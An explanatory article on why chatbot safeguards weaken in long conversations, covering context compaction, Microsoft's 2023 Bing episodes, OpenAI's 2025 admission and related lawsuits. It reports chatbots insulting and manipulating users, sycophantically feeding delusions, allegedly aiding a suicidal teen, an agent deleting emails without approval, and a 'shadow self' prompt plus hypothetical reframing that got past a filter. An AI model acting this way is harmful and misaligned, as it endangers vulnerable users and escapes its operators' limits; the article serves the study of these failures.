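# Why chatbot safeguards weaken in long conversations: what Microsoft and OpenAI acknowledged, and what the evidence shows

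## What happens inside a chatbot conversation as it gets longer?

In February 2023, Microsoft told early users of its Bing chatbot in *The new Bing & Edge* that very long chat sessions could confuse the underlying model. In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* that ChatGPT's safeguards, the measures meant to prevent harmful replies, can become less reliable as a conversation gets longer.

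Both chatbots run on large language models, which are programs that developers train on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next, and then train further to behave as helpful assistants. Training sets a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. The weights stay the same throughout a conversation, and only the text that the model receives changes.

### How a chatbot writes each reply

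A turn is one user message and the chatbot's reply, which is also how Microsoft counted turns in Bing's sessions. A chat model retains nothing between turns. OpenAI tells developers in its guide to conversation state that each request to a model is "independent and stateless", so their software must attach the earlier messages and replies to every new request. At turn 40, the app sends the 39 earlier turns along with the new message, and the model processes all of that text to write one reply. OpenAI will store the conversation if developers prefer, but the model still has to process the old text, and OpenAI charges for it each time.

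Context is all the text the model reads before it writes its next reply, and the context window is the most text it can read at once. Developers measure both in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. According to *Context windows*, Anthropic's guide for developers using its Claude models, each reply becomes part of the input for the next turn. The model's earlier replies therefore influence its later ones.

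A developer can give a model a conversation containing replies it didn't write. In some of its safety tests, Anthropic takes a real conversation that an older Claude model handled, in some cases badly, and has a newer model write the next reply. Anthropic says the newer model reads the old dialogue as its own and tries to stay consistent with it, which makes it harder to change course.

### One conversation, from turn 1 to turn 200

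A chatbot conversation starts with the system prompt, a set of instructions that the company places before the user's first message and that the user usually does not see. In an illustration for Claude Code, its programming tool, Anthropic shows a system prompt of 4,200 tokens, or roughly ten pages. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, joined real ChatGPT conversations end to end until they had about 101,000 tokens, which took 257 user turns on average, or about 393 tokens a turn.

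Suppose a user called Dana starts a chat with these proportions. She has just separated from her partner and is sleeping badly, so she asks for advice about sleep. After the model's first reply, the company's instructions make up 91% of the text. Their share falls below half at turn 11, and is 18% by turn 50 and 5% by turn 200. The other 95%, nearly 200 pages, consists of Dana's messages and the model's replies.

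These figures are only a rough guide. A coding tool's system prompt may be longer or shorter than a chat app's, and the logs come from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are old models. Many current models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and Anthropic keeps that reasoning in the context by default on its newer models, so the company's share of the text would shrink faster there. That share also doesn't measure influence, because a model can obey a single sentence at the top of a long document. Experiments are needed to show whether it still does so at turn 200. Few chats get that long, since Microsoft found in 2023 that only about 1% of Bing chats had 50 or more messages.

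### What happens when the window fills

Context windows vary widely between products. OpenAI's *Pricing* page listed a 27,000-token window for free ChatGPT in June 2026. Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* equates 200,000 tokens with about 500 pages, and lists a million tokens for the newest Claude models. Dana's conversation would fill the smallest of these windows near turn 58, or earlier in practice, because saved memories and the model's internal processing also take up space. A million-token window would hold about 2,500 turns of her conversation.

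Once the window is full, the app has to remove something. The simplest method is to drop the oldest text first, which Anthropic mentions as an option for chat apps such as its own. Suppose that at turn 12 Dana wrote, "If I ever ask you to help me write to my ex, remind me why I decided not to." In a 27,000-token window, that message drops out at about turn 70. If she asks for help with the letter at turn 75, the model no longer has her earlier message and may help without reminding her.

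The company's own instructions need not suffer the same fate. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, offers two such methods in its testing software, one that trims old messages and one that summarises them. In UK AISI's *Compaction*, the manual for this feature, both methods keep the system messages whole. If a chat app trims in this way, the company's share of the text stops falling once the window is full:

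| After turn | Tokens written so far, with the system prompt | Company's share, million-token window | Company's share, 27,000-token window, oldest turns dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,593 | 91% | 91% |
| 10 | 8,130 | 52% | 52% |
| 50 | 23,850 | 18% | 18% |
| 100 | 43,500 | 10% | 16% |
| 200 | 82,800 | 5% | 16% |

The other common method is to summarise the conversation, which developers call compaction. According to Anthropic's *How context affects Claude's performance and cost*, the app holds back the user's new message, asks the model to summarise everything so far, replaces the conversation with that summary, and then passes on the new message. On paid Claude plans this happens automatically near the limit if the user has code execution switched on. Apps do this to make room, and also because the quality of responses degrades as a conversation grows, according to Anthropic's *Compaction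 overview*. If a summary of 1,000 tokens replaced Dana's first 58 turns, the company's share would rise back to about 80%.

So a summary can restore the balance between the company's text and the rest, but it loses detail. Under the institute's default instructions, a summary should cover the task, its current state, important discoveries, next steps and any context worth preserving. A request like Dana's at turn 12 doesn't fit neatly into any of these categories. Wang and colleagues put similar standing instructions in long texts and had several models summarise the texts. On average, 17% of the instructions survived, but only about 1% did in the many-turn chats. The 1% figure probably overstates the risk of losing Dana's request, because each of those chats combined more than a hundred separate conversations, and a summary of one continuous exchange has fewer topics to cover.

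In another test, with a single task, the same researchers told an AI agent, a model that can act through software tools, to suggest emails for deletion but delete nothing until told to. It deleted no emails before the summary in any of the 100 sessions. After the summary, it deleted emails without approval in 30 sessions, and in 28 of those the summary had left out the instruction.

Whether a model keeps following a rule after the conversation is summarised depends heavily on where the rule was given. *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) found that summarising caused no extra violations of a rule in the system message, but raised violations by 50 percentage points when the same rule was a user's standing instruction. Norms that models had learned in training weakened by only 6 points.

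Users can rarely check what a summary has kept. The version OpenAI offers developers is encrypted and not meant to be readable by people. But after summarising, OpenAI's programming agent, Codex, warns users that long threads and repeated summaries can make the model less accurate, according to *Context Compaction Theory* (2026).

Starting a new chat clears the old text, and Microsoft gave Bing's users a broom icon to do this. In some products today, information can still carry over. Anthropic explains that Claude can save notes during one conversation and that the app inserts them at the start of the next, so something from Dana's 200 turns might reach a new chat.

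### Where the safeguards sit

Safety training teaches a model to refuse, redirect or respond with care. One method is reinforcement learning, in which the developer rewards the model for appropriate answers. Anthropic decides what counts as appropriate partly from people's feedback and partly from its own ideas about Claude's character. The training changes the model's weights, and a conversation cannot erase those changes. OpenAI writes that parts of the safety training may degrade over a long exchange, which probably means that the training is intact but produces the right reply less reliably when the conversation is very long.

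Instructions in the system prompt work differently, since the model receives them as text with every request and a company can rewrite them overnight. Anthropic's apps use a system prompt at the start of every conversation, but Anthropic's *System prompts* page has only one version for each current model, which applies to some chats with web search turned off. The programmer Simon Willison, who keeps a record of the changes, points out a new copyright rule in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics* (2026). Under the rule, once Claude has declined to reproduce a text, it should keep declining narrower or reworded requests for the rest of the conversation. The same update dropped explicit rules against inviting users to continue the conversation, according to an automated summary that Willison published.

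A safety classifier is a separate model that labels messages as safe or unsafe and can trigger a block. Microsoft (2023) defined classifiers more broadly for Bing's users, as machine learning models that help sort data into labelled categories. Companies use the labels in different ways. OpenAI automatically blocks replies that its classifiers identify as contrary to the model's safety training. Anthropic's classifier for suicide and self-harm brings up a banner with sources of human support. Classifiers also make mistakes, and OpenAI concedes that some content got through because its classifier rated it as less serious than it was.

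In December 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* still distinguished between protections trained into GPT-5.6 and the real-time checks and monitoring used alongside them.

Any of these can fail while the others still work. Suppose that at turn 150 Dana writes that she sees no point in going on. The model might answer badly, but the classifier might block the reply. Or the classifier might underrate the risk in her message while the model still directs her to a crisis line. Last week's update might have removed a line about checking on distressed users from the system prompt without changing the model's weights or the classifier. Anthropic runs its suicide and self-harm tests without the system prompt to get a clearer view of the model's own tendencies, so the scores describe the trained model, not the whole product that Dana uses.

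### Persona drift and policy drift

In persona drift, a model moves away from its trained assistant character during a conversation. At turn 1, Dana's chatbot answers as a polite assistant. By turn 150, after she has often confided in it late at night, it writes as a devoted companion who misses her when she logs off. It keeps that voice even for practical questions, such as how to descale a kettle.

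Policy drift is a model's growing departure, during a conversation, from rules it followed at the start. At turn 5, Dana asks whether she can take more of her sleeping pills than her doctor prescribed, and the chatbot declines to advise her and suggests a pharmacist. At turn 90, it talks in general terms about what doses people tolerate. At turn 160, it gives her a specific number of pills. The chatbot may have sounded like a courteous assistant throughout, and one that has become a devoted companion might still refuse to discuss the pills, so a test for one kind of drift can miss the other.

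The rules often come from a model specification, a document the developer publishes on how its models should behave. One example, Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, says that it plays a crucial role in training and that Claude's behaviour might not always live up to it. A non-manipulation clause in such a document forbids the model to influence users by deceptive or exploitative means. The clause affects Dana's conversation largely through training, so at turn 200 it protects her only as well as the trained behaviour has held up.

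## What did Microsoft say about Bing's long sessions in 2023?

On 7 February 2023, Microsoft opened a limited preview of the new Bing, which combined search with a chatbot (Microsoft, 2023). Within ten days, the company had blamed long conversations for some of the chatbot's strange replies and limited every session to five turns.

### The first ten days

Testers soon began to share hostile replies. When one user asked for showings of *Avatar: The Way of Water*, the chatbot insisted that it was 2022 and the film had not been released. When the user disagreed, it replied with insults such as "unreasonable and stubborn", according to Engadget's *Microsoft explains Bing's bizarre AI chat behavior* (2023).

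Matt O'Brien, a technology reporter at the Associated Press, had a worse experience. He recounts in *Is Bing too belligerent?* that the chatbot complained about earlier news coverage of its mistakes and denied making them. As the conversation went on, it compared him to Hitler, Pol Pot and Stalin and wrote that it had evidence tying him to a murder in the 1990s. Other testers posted replies in which the chatbot claimed to be human.

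In the best-known conversation, on the evening of 14 February, the *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose chatted with Bing for two hours. He published the transcript with his column, *A Conversation With Bing’s Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled* (2023). The chatbot called itself Sydney, Microsoft's code name for it during development. It said it loved Roose and tried to persuade him that he was unhappily married and should leave his wife.

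### Microsoft's explanation

On 15 February, the night before Roose's column appeared, Microsoft published a blog post, *The new Bing & Edge – Learning from our first week*. It was mostly upbeat, and Microsoft reported that 71% of testers had given the AI-powered answers a thumbs up. But Microsoft also wrote that in "long, extended chat sessions of 15 or more questions", Bing could become repetitive, or users could provoke it into replies that were unhelpful or didn't fit its "designed tone".

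Microsoft gave two causes. First, in a very long session, the model could lose track of which question it was answering. Microsoft thought it might need to add a tool for clearing the context. Second, the model sometimes picked up the tone of the user's messages and answered in a style Microsoft hadn't intended. Microsoft said this took a lot of prompting, so most people wouldn't run into it, and that it was considering giving users finer control.

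In the post, Microsoft introduced both causes with the words "We believe" and gave no data on either. It didn't compare the rate of bad replies at turn 5 with the rate at turn 15 or 50, or explain where the figure of 15 came from. Confusion, as Microsoft described it, grows with the length of the session, while mirroring depends on what the user writes. A long session mainly gives the user more chances to write something the chatbot will mirror.

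### The cap, and how Microsoft loosened it

On 17 February, Microsoft limited users to 5 turns a session and 50 a day. It said that the vast majority of people found their answers within 5 turns and that about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. A spokesperson told Prakash (2023, *Microsoft may limit how long people can talk to its ChatGPT-powered Bing*) that 90% of conversations had fewer than 15 messages. If Microsoft counted both sides' messages, 50 messages would be 25 turns.

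These figures show that long conversations were rare, but not how often they went wrong. In NPR's *Microsoft’s new AI chatbot has been saying some ‘crazy and unhinged things’* (2023), Microsoft vice president Yusuf Mehdi said there were "literally a handful" of bad cases among roughly a million testers. With that many testers, even 1% of conversations would be thousands of long chats, so if Mehdi was right, nearly all of them passed without serious trouble. But he was probably counting only the cases that reached Microsoft or the press.

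Many testers wanted longer chats back. On 21 February, in *The new Bing and Edge – Increasing Limits on Chat Sessions*, Microsoft announced a slightly higher cap and said that its internal testing would not typically find such "long and intricate" sessions. Digital Trends (2023), Neowin's *Bing Chat now has 120 daily turns* and Pureinfotech's *Microsoft ups Bing AI chats per session and day limits* (2023) reported further increases through March. The last increase in the table comes from Neowin's *Microsoft Bing Chat expands to 300 daily turns and 30 in-session turns* (2023).

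| Date in 2023 | Turns per session | Turns per day |
|---|---|---|
| 17 February | 5 | 50 |
| 21 February | 6 | 60 |
| 24 February | 6 | 100 |
| Early March | 8 | 120 |
| 8 March | 10 | 120 |
| Mid-March | 15 | 150 |
| 25 March | 20 | 200 |
| 1 June | 30 | 300 |

By June, sessions could be twice as long as those in which Microsoft had first found problems. Mehdi wrote on 8 March that steady engineering progress had made the company confident enough to expand. Microsoft evidently thought it could make longer sessions safe enough by changing other parts of the product.

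Microsoft made several changes around the same time as the cap, which makes the cap's own effect hard to judge. NPR found that the chatbot now responded to many questions by politely refusing to continue the conversation. O'Brien (2023) reported in *Microsoft to launch Bing chatbot on smartphones after curbing its wayward A.I.* that Microsoft had also instructed the chatbot to avoid tough questions. In its release notes, Microsoft announced a turn counter, a choice of chat tones and a fix for behaviour that had made some replies "appear defensive or adversarial".

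### Does length explain what happened?

Roose's transcript is the best public test of Microsoft's explanation because it is complete and 61 turns long. In the first 14 turns, which are mild, the chatbot declines to reveal its rules, says it feels good about them, and describes the Northern Lights.

At turn 15, Roose brought up Carl Jung's idea of a "shadow self", the part of a person that holds repressed desires. At turn 16, he asked the chatbot to tap into its own shadow self and be as unfiltered as possible. The chatbot replied that this was "just an experiment", then wrote that it was tired of its rules and wanted to be alive. The timing fits Microsoft's post, which puts the start of problems at turn 15, but the request alone is enough to explain the reply, and a user could have made it at turn 2.

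The safeguards outside the model worked unevenly. At turn 21, Roose asked what destructive acts would appeal to the shadow self, and the chatbot's list vanished partway through, apparently because a safety filter had caught it. Three turns later he asked again, stressing that the scenario was hypothetical, and a similar list stayed up, including manipulating users into doing illegal or dangerous things. The filter deleted two more replies, at turns 25 and 39, so it was still active well into the conversation.

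The chatbot declared its love at turn 44. Roose had just told it that he trusted and liked it, and had asked it for a secret, so mirroring could explain the warmth. Roose then said that he was happily married and not in love with the chatbot, and he asked several times to change the subject. The chatbot replied that he and his wife didn't love each other. Mirroring can't explain this response, because matching his tone would have made the chatbot less affectionate.

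Repetition better explains turns 46 to 58, where every reply ends with the same three questions: "Do you believe me? Do you trust me? Do you like me?" The model's input includes its own earlier replies, so after a few turns the context contained pages of romantic declarations, and another was a likely continuation. If this explanation is right, the conversation's length mattered mainly because those declarations filled it.

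The confusion that Microsoft described is harder to find in Roose's conversation. At turn 59, he asked for help buying a rake, and the chatbot gave him ordinary advice on materials, handles and tines, so it could still identify a question and answer it. Two turns later, it was talking about love again.

Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Roose in an interview the day after the chat that he didn't know why the chatbot had declared its love, but that the conversation's length and wide range may have contributed.

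Other hostile replies came much sooner. O'Brien reported that Bing became defensive with the AP after only a few questions about its earlier errors. The *Avatar* quarrel began when Bing got the date wrong while answering an ordinary search request. The student Marvin von Hagen had published Bing's hidden instructions. When he later asked the chatbot what it thought of him, it found his posts through a web search and called him a potential threat.

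Von Hagen's case suggests that search results could also cause trouble, which Microsoft's post did not mention. Bing gave the model top search results along with the conversation, so an article or post criticising Bing could enter the context on the first turn. This may also be why the chatbot complained to O'Brien about news coverage, though nobody has published the text the model received.

Conversation length can therefore help explain why Roose's chatbot kept returning to love, and perhaps why the insults to O'Brien grew so extreme, but not why a search assistant became defensive within a few questions. A five-turn cap would have prevented most of Roose's conversation, but not necessarily the argument over the film.

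### Later accounts and rival explanations

A somewhat different version of the confusion theory appeared as Microsoft relaxed the cap. According to gHacks' *Microsoft increases Bing Chat turns to 200/20 per day*, the company realised that in longer sessions the model sometimes couldn't distinguish its own answers from search results and users' messages, so it added a tagging system to help the model tell them apart.

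Roose's transcript offers some support for this. At turn 48 the chatbot wrote, "you're not a human. You're a human." At turn 50 it repeated his question about its new responsibilities almost word for word, with the roles reversed. These replies look more like confusion about who was speaking than confusion about the question. However, gHacks doesn't name anyone at Microsoft as the source of the account, and Microsoft's later document on Bing's safety doesn't mention it.

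The main rival explanation is that Bing's model itself had weaker safeguards than ChatGPT. Both used OpenAI's technology, but O'Brien noted that ChatGPT was far less likely to produce insults and usually declined or dodged provocative questions. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, told him it was "utterly bizarre" that Microsoft had decided to remove ChatGPT's guardrails. Narayanan overstated the change, since a filter was visibly deleting replies in Roose's chat, but the model's own training may well have been weaker or less complete.

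In February, it wasn't clear to the public which model Bing used. Jordi Ribas, who ran Bing, told O'Brien that the technology was GPT-3.5. Microsoft later said that Bing ran on GPT-4, which OpenAI didn't release to the public until March. In Microsoft Research's *AI Frontiers with Hanna Wallach* (2023), Wallach, who led Microsoft's research on harmful content in Bing's chatbot, says that her colleagues began evaluating an early version of GPT-4 in the summer of 2022. They found that some of GPT-3's risks remained or had grown, and that there were new ones, including "highly persuasive language".

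Microsoft had earlier tested a prototype called Sydney in India, and in November 2022 a user posted on the company's support forum what appeared to be hostile replies from it.

An unfinished or differently trained model would explain the hostility in short exchanges, which conversation length can't explain. This is also compatible with drift, because a weakly trained assistant character might break down sooner in a long or emotional conversation. Outsiders couldn't separate the two effects. They would have had to run the same Bing model on the same questions with and without a long history, and compare the results with those of a better-trained model.

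### What Microsoft had promised in writing

Microsoft had already published rules for building AI products, the Responsible AI Standard, in 2022. Wallach says it sets out three stages: identify possible harms, measure how common and serious they are, and mitigate them. Going straight from identifying a harm to mitigating it "doesn't cut it", she says, because developers also need measurements to find out whether a fix works. In the case of long sessions, testers and journalists identified the problem, and Microsoft introduced a cap within days. The public saw no measurements of the problem, though Microsoft may have made some privately.

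Microsoft did have a way to test whole conversations. Its responsible AI document *The new Bing* (2023), last updated that April, explains that an automated agent played the user in simulated chats, which GPT-4 then labelled for harmful content. The document says that Microsoft developed Bing in line with the Standard. It calls the problem in long sessions "conversational drift" and describes the replies as repetitive, unhelpful or inconsistent with the intended tone, but it doesn't give a cause or report how often the problem occurred at any session length. Microsoft (2024) kept the passage on drift almost unchanged in the version it published the following February, after renaming the product Copilot in Bing.

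No public model specification appears to have covered Bing at the time. Bing's terms of use and code of conduct set rules for users. The rules for the model were in the system prompt, which Microsoft called the metaprompt and kept confidential, although von Hagen and others had extracted it. OpenAI didn't publish its first Model Spec until May 2024. Wallach argues that developers must decide and specify what a product should and shouldn't do, but Microsoft released no such detailed policy for Bing.

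The April document's examples of harmful output include violence, hateful speech and inaccurate information, but not manipulation of the user. Microsoft thus publicly treated the chatbot's pressure on a married man to leave his wife largely as a problem of tone. Narayanan called that framing "disingenuous" and pointed out that the chatbot could defame people and leave users deeply disturbed.

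## What did OpenAI admit about ChatGPT in 2025?

By August 2025, ChatGPT had over 700 million weekly users, according to Psychiatric Times' *OpenAI Finally Admits ChatGPT Causes Psychiatric Harm* (2025), far more than had tested Bing. OpenAI made its admission about long conversations on 26 August in *Helping people when they need it most*, a blog post about users in mental or emotional distress.

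### The wording of the admission

OpenAI wrote that its safeguards work more reliably in "common, short exchanges" and "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions". It explained that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as the exchange grows. For example, it said, ChatGPT may correctly point to a suicide hotline when a user first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages it might give an answer that goes against the safeguards.

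OpenAI acknowledged that such failures occur, but hedged almost every claim with "sometimes", "may" or "might". It didn't say how often they occur, how long a conversation runs before the decline begins, or which models it meant. GPT-5 had just replaced GPT-4o as ChatGPT's default model, and OpenAI reported that GPT-5 gave at least 25% fewer "non-ideal" responses in mental health emergencies. It didn't say whether that improvement held in long conversations.

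OpenAI's example is ambiguous, because many messages "over a long period of time" could mean one very long conversation or months of separate chats. OpenAI had at least considered the second possibility, since it said it was researching how to make the model respond appropriately when someone expresses suicidal intent in one chat and later starts another.

The hotline example concerns self-harm, and OpenAI's post does not mention manipulation. The post also treats delusions as a separate problem. In its example, a user who hasn't slept for two nights says he is invincible and can drive around the clock, and ChatGPT reinforces the idea by exploring it with curiosity. That could happen on the first turn of a conversation. Psychiatric Times reported that on 4 August, three weeks before the post, OpenAI admitted ChatGPT had been "too agreeable" and had missed signs of delusion or emotional dependency.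 If safety training in general weakens over a long exchange, training against manipulation may weaken too, but OpenAI did not claim this.

### The Raine lawsuit

OpenAI wrote that "recent heartbreaking cases" had led it to publish sooner than planned, but it did not name anyone involved. The same day, Matthew and Maria Raine sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over the death of their son Adam. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) lists their claims as wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence.

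Adam Raine was 16 when he died by suicide on 11 April 2025. The *First Amended Complaint*, which Edelson PC prepared for his parents that October, sets out their allegations most fully. They allege that he began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and was confiding in it by late autumn. According to them, it later gave him information about suicide methods, urged him to hide his intentions from his family and offered to draft a suicide note. They also allege that it claimed to know him better than his brother did. OpenAI's August post doesn't address that kind of reply, which rules against manipulation are meant to prevent.

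*News Alert* (2025), a summary of the amended complaint published by the family's side, gives figures on his ChatGPT use. In January he had a few dozen "chats" a day, 1.6% of which contained self-harm language. By April he had 300 a day, and 17% did. "Chats" probably means messages, since the complaint elsewhere mentions over 300 messages in a single day. If so, messages with self-harm language rose from about one a day at most to about 50. These figures show how much more he came to rely on ChatGPT, but they cover thousands of exchanges over several months, so they can't show whether its replies worsened as any one conversation grew longer.

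In fact, the family's main theory isn't drift. They argue that ChatGPT was "functioning exactly as designed", and they base this on changes to OpenAI's written rules:

- From 2022, OpenAI's guidelines told ChatGPT to refuse requests for self-harm content.
- In May 2024, days before GPT-4o's release, the first Model Spec instead told it to let users feel heard, offer crisis resources and not "change or quit the conversation".
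- In February 2025, OpenAI left self-harm off its list of disallowed content and covered it in a section on taking extra care in risky situations.

The rule about staying in the conversation could explain why ChatGPT kept talking to Adam, but not the worst of the alleged replies. The February version also said that the assistant must not encourage or enable self-harm, so those replies violated the written rules if the allegations are accurate. The cause might be the length of the exchanges, sycophancy (agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of their interests), or training that was too weak from the start.

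### OpenAI's defence and the state of the case

OpenAI responded in court on 25 November 2025. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that the company's lawyers called the death a tragedy but argued that Adam's full chat history shows ChatGPT didn't cause it. They said he told the chatbot that he had had suicidal thoughts for years before using it, and that people he turned to had ignored him. They also said ChatGPT directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times.

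*OpenAI denies ChatGPT caused teenager's suicide, claims 16-year-old misused chatbot* (Davies, 2025) reports that OpenAI also blamed the teenager's "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of the product. The company argued that he should not have used ChatGPT without a parent's consent or bypassed its protective measures. Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, replied that OpenAI had ignored the evidence that it rushed GPT-4o to market without full testing.

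The 100 referrals are consistent with the failure OpenAI had described in August, in which a model gives the right answer at first and a harmful one later. Their timing and what ChatGPT wrote between them matter more than their number. The referrals may also have been fairly rare. If the family's figures for March and April are daily averages, Adam's exchanges contained about 1,200 messages with self-harm language in those weeks alone, or about 12 for every referral if there were only slightly more than 100 referrals. Not every such message called for a referral, and the two sides may have counted differently.

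The claim of "unforeseeable use" is harder to reconcile with the August post, in which OpenAI had already told the public that its safeguards could fail in long conversations with people in crisis. OpenAI could still argue that it hadn't foreseen this in April, or that the phrase referred to how Adam got around the protections.

OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) says that the original complaint quoted his chats selectively. OpenAI gave the court the transcripts under seal, then added in December that the family had chosen to keep only part of them sealed.

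In the Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026), dated 3 February, Judge Stephen Murphy granted a request to coordinate the case with 11 other lawsuits against OpenAI and paused all 12 until a judge was assigned to the group. OpenAI supported the request, while Matthew Raine opposed it. Tech Justice Law Project, which represents several of the plaintiffs, says in its *Case Update* that the lawsuits all allege that GPT-4o is a defective product.

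The proceedings were still being organised that summer. MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reported on 4 August that Judge Ethan Schulman had approved the plaintiffs' lead lawyers and that Microsoft is now also a defendant. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reported that the same group filed four more suits in October and expected them to join the proceedings. Eight states sued that week over OpenAI's public claims about safety. The allegations about Adam's death and OpenAI's answer to them have yet to go to trial.

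### When did OpenAI know?

OpenAI introduced its admission with the words "We have learned over time", so it knew of the problem before 26 August, but it gave no date. In Edelson PC's complaint, the Raines say that OpenAI either found the weakness while testing GPT-4o before its release in May 2024, or found it in the months that followed and kept the model on the market. Both possibilities fit the phrase. The family also overstates the post when they write that OpenAI acknowledged long exchanges as the way people actually use ChatGPT, since the company had called short exchanges "common".

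Microsoft's trouble with Bing, which ran on OpenAI's technology, was a public warning to OpenAI. But Microsoft described a problem of tone and confusion, so OpenAI may not have concluded that replies to suicidal users would also get worse.

In March 2025, a few weeks before Adam Raine died, Altman and other OpenAI leaders received a wave of emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, a *New York Times* investigation by Hill and Valentino-DeVries, describes the emails as one of the first signs of trouble. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told the reporters that the company hadn't seen this behaviour before.

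According to Slashdot's summary of the investigation, *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*, the reporters interviewed more than 40 current and former employees and found that OpenAI had not fully tested ChatGPT for sycophancy by that spring. The team responsible for the chatbot's tone had raised concerns that the spring model was too eager to validate users and keep them talking. The company overruled the team after trials showed that people kept coming back. This is strong evidence that OpenAI had warnings about flattery, but it doesn't show whether anyone there had tested long conversations.

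OpenAI published the GPT-5 System Card, a safety report, on 7 August 2025. The marketing news site PPC Land reports that, by the Raines' reading of it, GPT-4o succeeded in 100% of OpenAI's self-harm tests with a single prompt but only 73.5% of those with several turns. OpenAI therefore had a failure figure for multi-turn conversations at least 19 days before it wrote in a post that safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable", but it didn't include the figure there. The multi-turn tests may have been harder in other ways, and two results aren't enough to show whether safety falls steadily or drops after a certain point.

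Outside researchers who studied how chatbots respond to questions about suicide acknowledged that they hadn't tried any multi-turn interaction either (Fortune, 2025).

OpenAI probably had no proper test of long conversations about mental health when it released GPT-4o. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) listed simulations of such conversations among the company's "new evaluation methods". If they were new then, "learned over time" most likely means that OpenAI noticed the problem in users' real conversations before it could measure it well. In a later post on safety measures, OpenAI still called recognising risk that only becomes clear over time "a difficult, long-term challenge".

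### Allan Brooks's million-word conversation

Very long conversations can also go wrong when nobody mentions self-harm. In May 2025, Allan Brooks, a 47-year-old Canadian with no history of mental illness, spent 21 days talking to ChatGPT about mathematics. *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT’s delusional spirals* (Zeff, 2025) recounts that he came to believe he had discovered a new form of maths powerful enough to take down the internet, and that the chatbot's reassurances drew him further into this belief. Steven Adler, a safety researcher who had left OpenAI the year before, later analysed the conversation.

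The conversation was about a million words long, or almost 48,000 words a day. That is roughly 1.3 million tokens, too many for even a million-token context window. By the end, the model can't have had the whole conversation in its context, while Brooks had received three weeks of encouragement.

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, told the *New York Times* that the model was running on overdrive to agree with Brooks, according to Fortune (2025). This points to sycophancy, which can appear in a model's first reply. A long conversation could still have made the harm worse, because each reassurance gave Brooks a reason to go on and may have made the next one more likely, as with Bing's declarations of love to Roose.

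OpenAI's August admission doesn't fit this case well. A user who thinks he has made a mathematical discovery doesn't obviously trigger a rule about self-harm, so there may have been no correct early response that later broke down. Brooks has also sued, in one of the 12 coordinated cases. In Tech Justice Law Project's *Amended Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2025), he alleges that OpenAI cut short its safety testing and designed ChatGPT to be "addictive, deceptive and sycophantic". He says the resulting mental health crisis damaged his finances and reputation.

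### OpenAI's statement beside Microsoft's

Both companies accepted that long conversations caused problems, but they described different failures.

| | Microsoft, February 2023 | OpenAI, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| What it blamed | The model lost track of the question or mirrored the user's tone | Parts of the safety training "may degrade" |
| What it conceded | Replies could be repetitive, unhelpful or off-tone | Replies could go against safeguards for people at risk of suicide |
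| Where trouble starts | 15 or more questions | No figure |
| How often it happens | No figure | No figure |
| Limit on conversation length | 5 turns a session, imposed two days later | None announced |

OpenAI admitted a more serious failure than Microsoft did. A chatbot that becomes repetitive or rude is a poor product, but a suicidal user could die if a chatbot stops directing them to help. Microsoft was more specific about causes, while OpenAI didn't explain what makes safeguards "degrade" in long conversations. Microsoft also gave a threshold of 15 questions, which outsiders could compare with transcripts such as Roose's, but OpenAI published nothing comparable for them to check.

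The companies also differed over how responsible the user was. Microsoft stressed how much prompting it took to produce the wrong tone, implying that the user was partly responsible. In August, OpenAI attributed the weakness to its own model and classifiers, but three months later its lawyers argued that a 16-year-old had misused the product.

Neither company reported how often its model answered the same message safely early in a conversation compared with late in one. OpenAI said in August that it was already strengthening its safeguards for long conversations, and by then ChatGPT was suggesting breaks during very long sessions. A week later, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) previewed the company's plans for the next 120 days, which included sending some conversations that showed signs of acute distress to models that reason for longer before answering.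 Long conversations were not among the four focus areas it listed.

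## Do safe replies become rarer as a conversation grows?

Outside researchers have tried to provide the measurements that Microsoft and OpenAI did not publish. Safe replies became rarer in two tests with long conversations, but neither test shows that length alone caused the decline.

### More replies, more chances to fail

One objection to the idea that safeguards weaken is that a long conversation contains more replies, so it is more likely to contain a bad one even if the model never gets worse.

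Let p be the per-reply failure rate, the chance that a given reply breaks the rules. The chance that a reply is fine is then 1 − p. If replies are independent of one another, the chance that all n replies are fine is (1 − p)ⁿ. The cumulative failure chance, meaning the chance that at least one reply in the conversation breaks the rules, is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose Dana's chatbot breaks the rules in 0.1% of its replies, at turn 1 and turn 200 alike. Over 200 replies, she has an 18% chance of getting at least one bad reply, even though the chatbot hasn't degraded. If it does degrade, with the rate climbing evenly from 0.1% at the first reply to 1% at the last, her chance is about 67%.

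| Replies so far | Cumulative failure chance, constant 0.1% rate | Cumulative failure chance, rate climbing from 0.1% to 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 1.2% |
| 50 | 4.9% | 10% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 28% |
| 200 | 18% | 67% |

After 10 replies the two chatbots are almost impossible to tell apart, so a short test would miss the difference. The cumulative chance alone can't show whether the rate rises during a conversation, because a chatbot with a constant rate of 0.55% per reply would also reach 67% after 200 replies. Researchers have to compare the per-reply rate at different points in the conversation.

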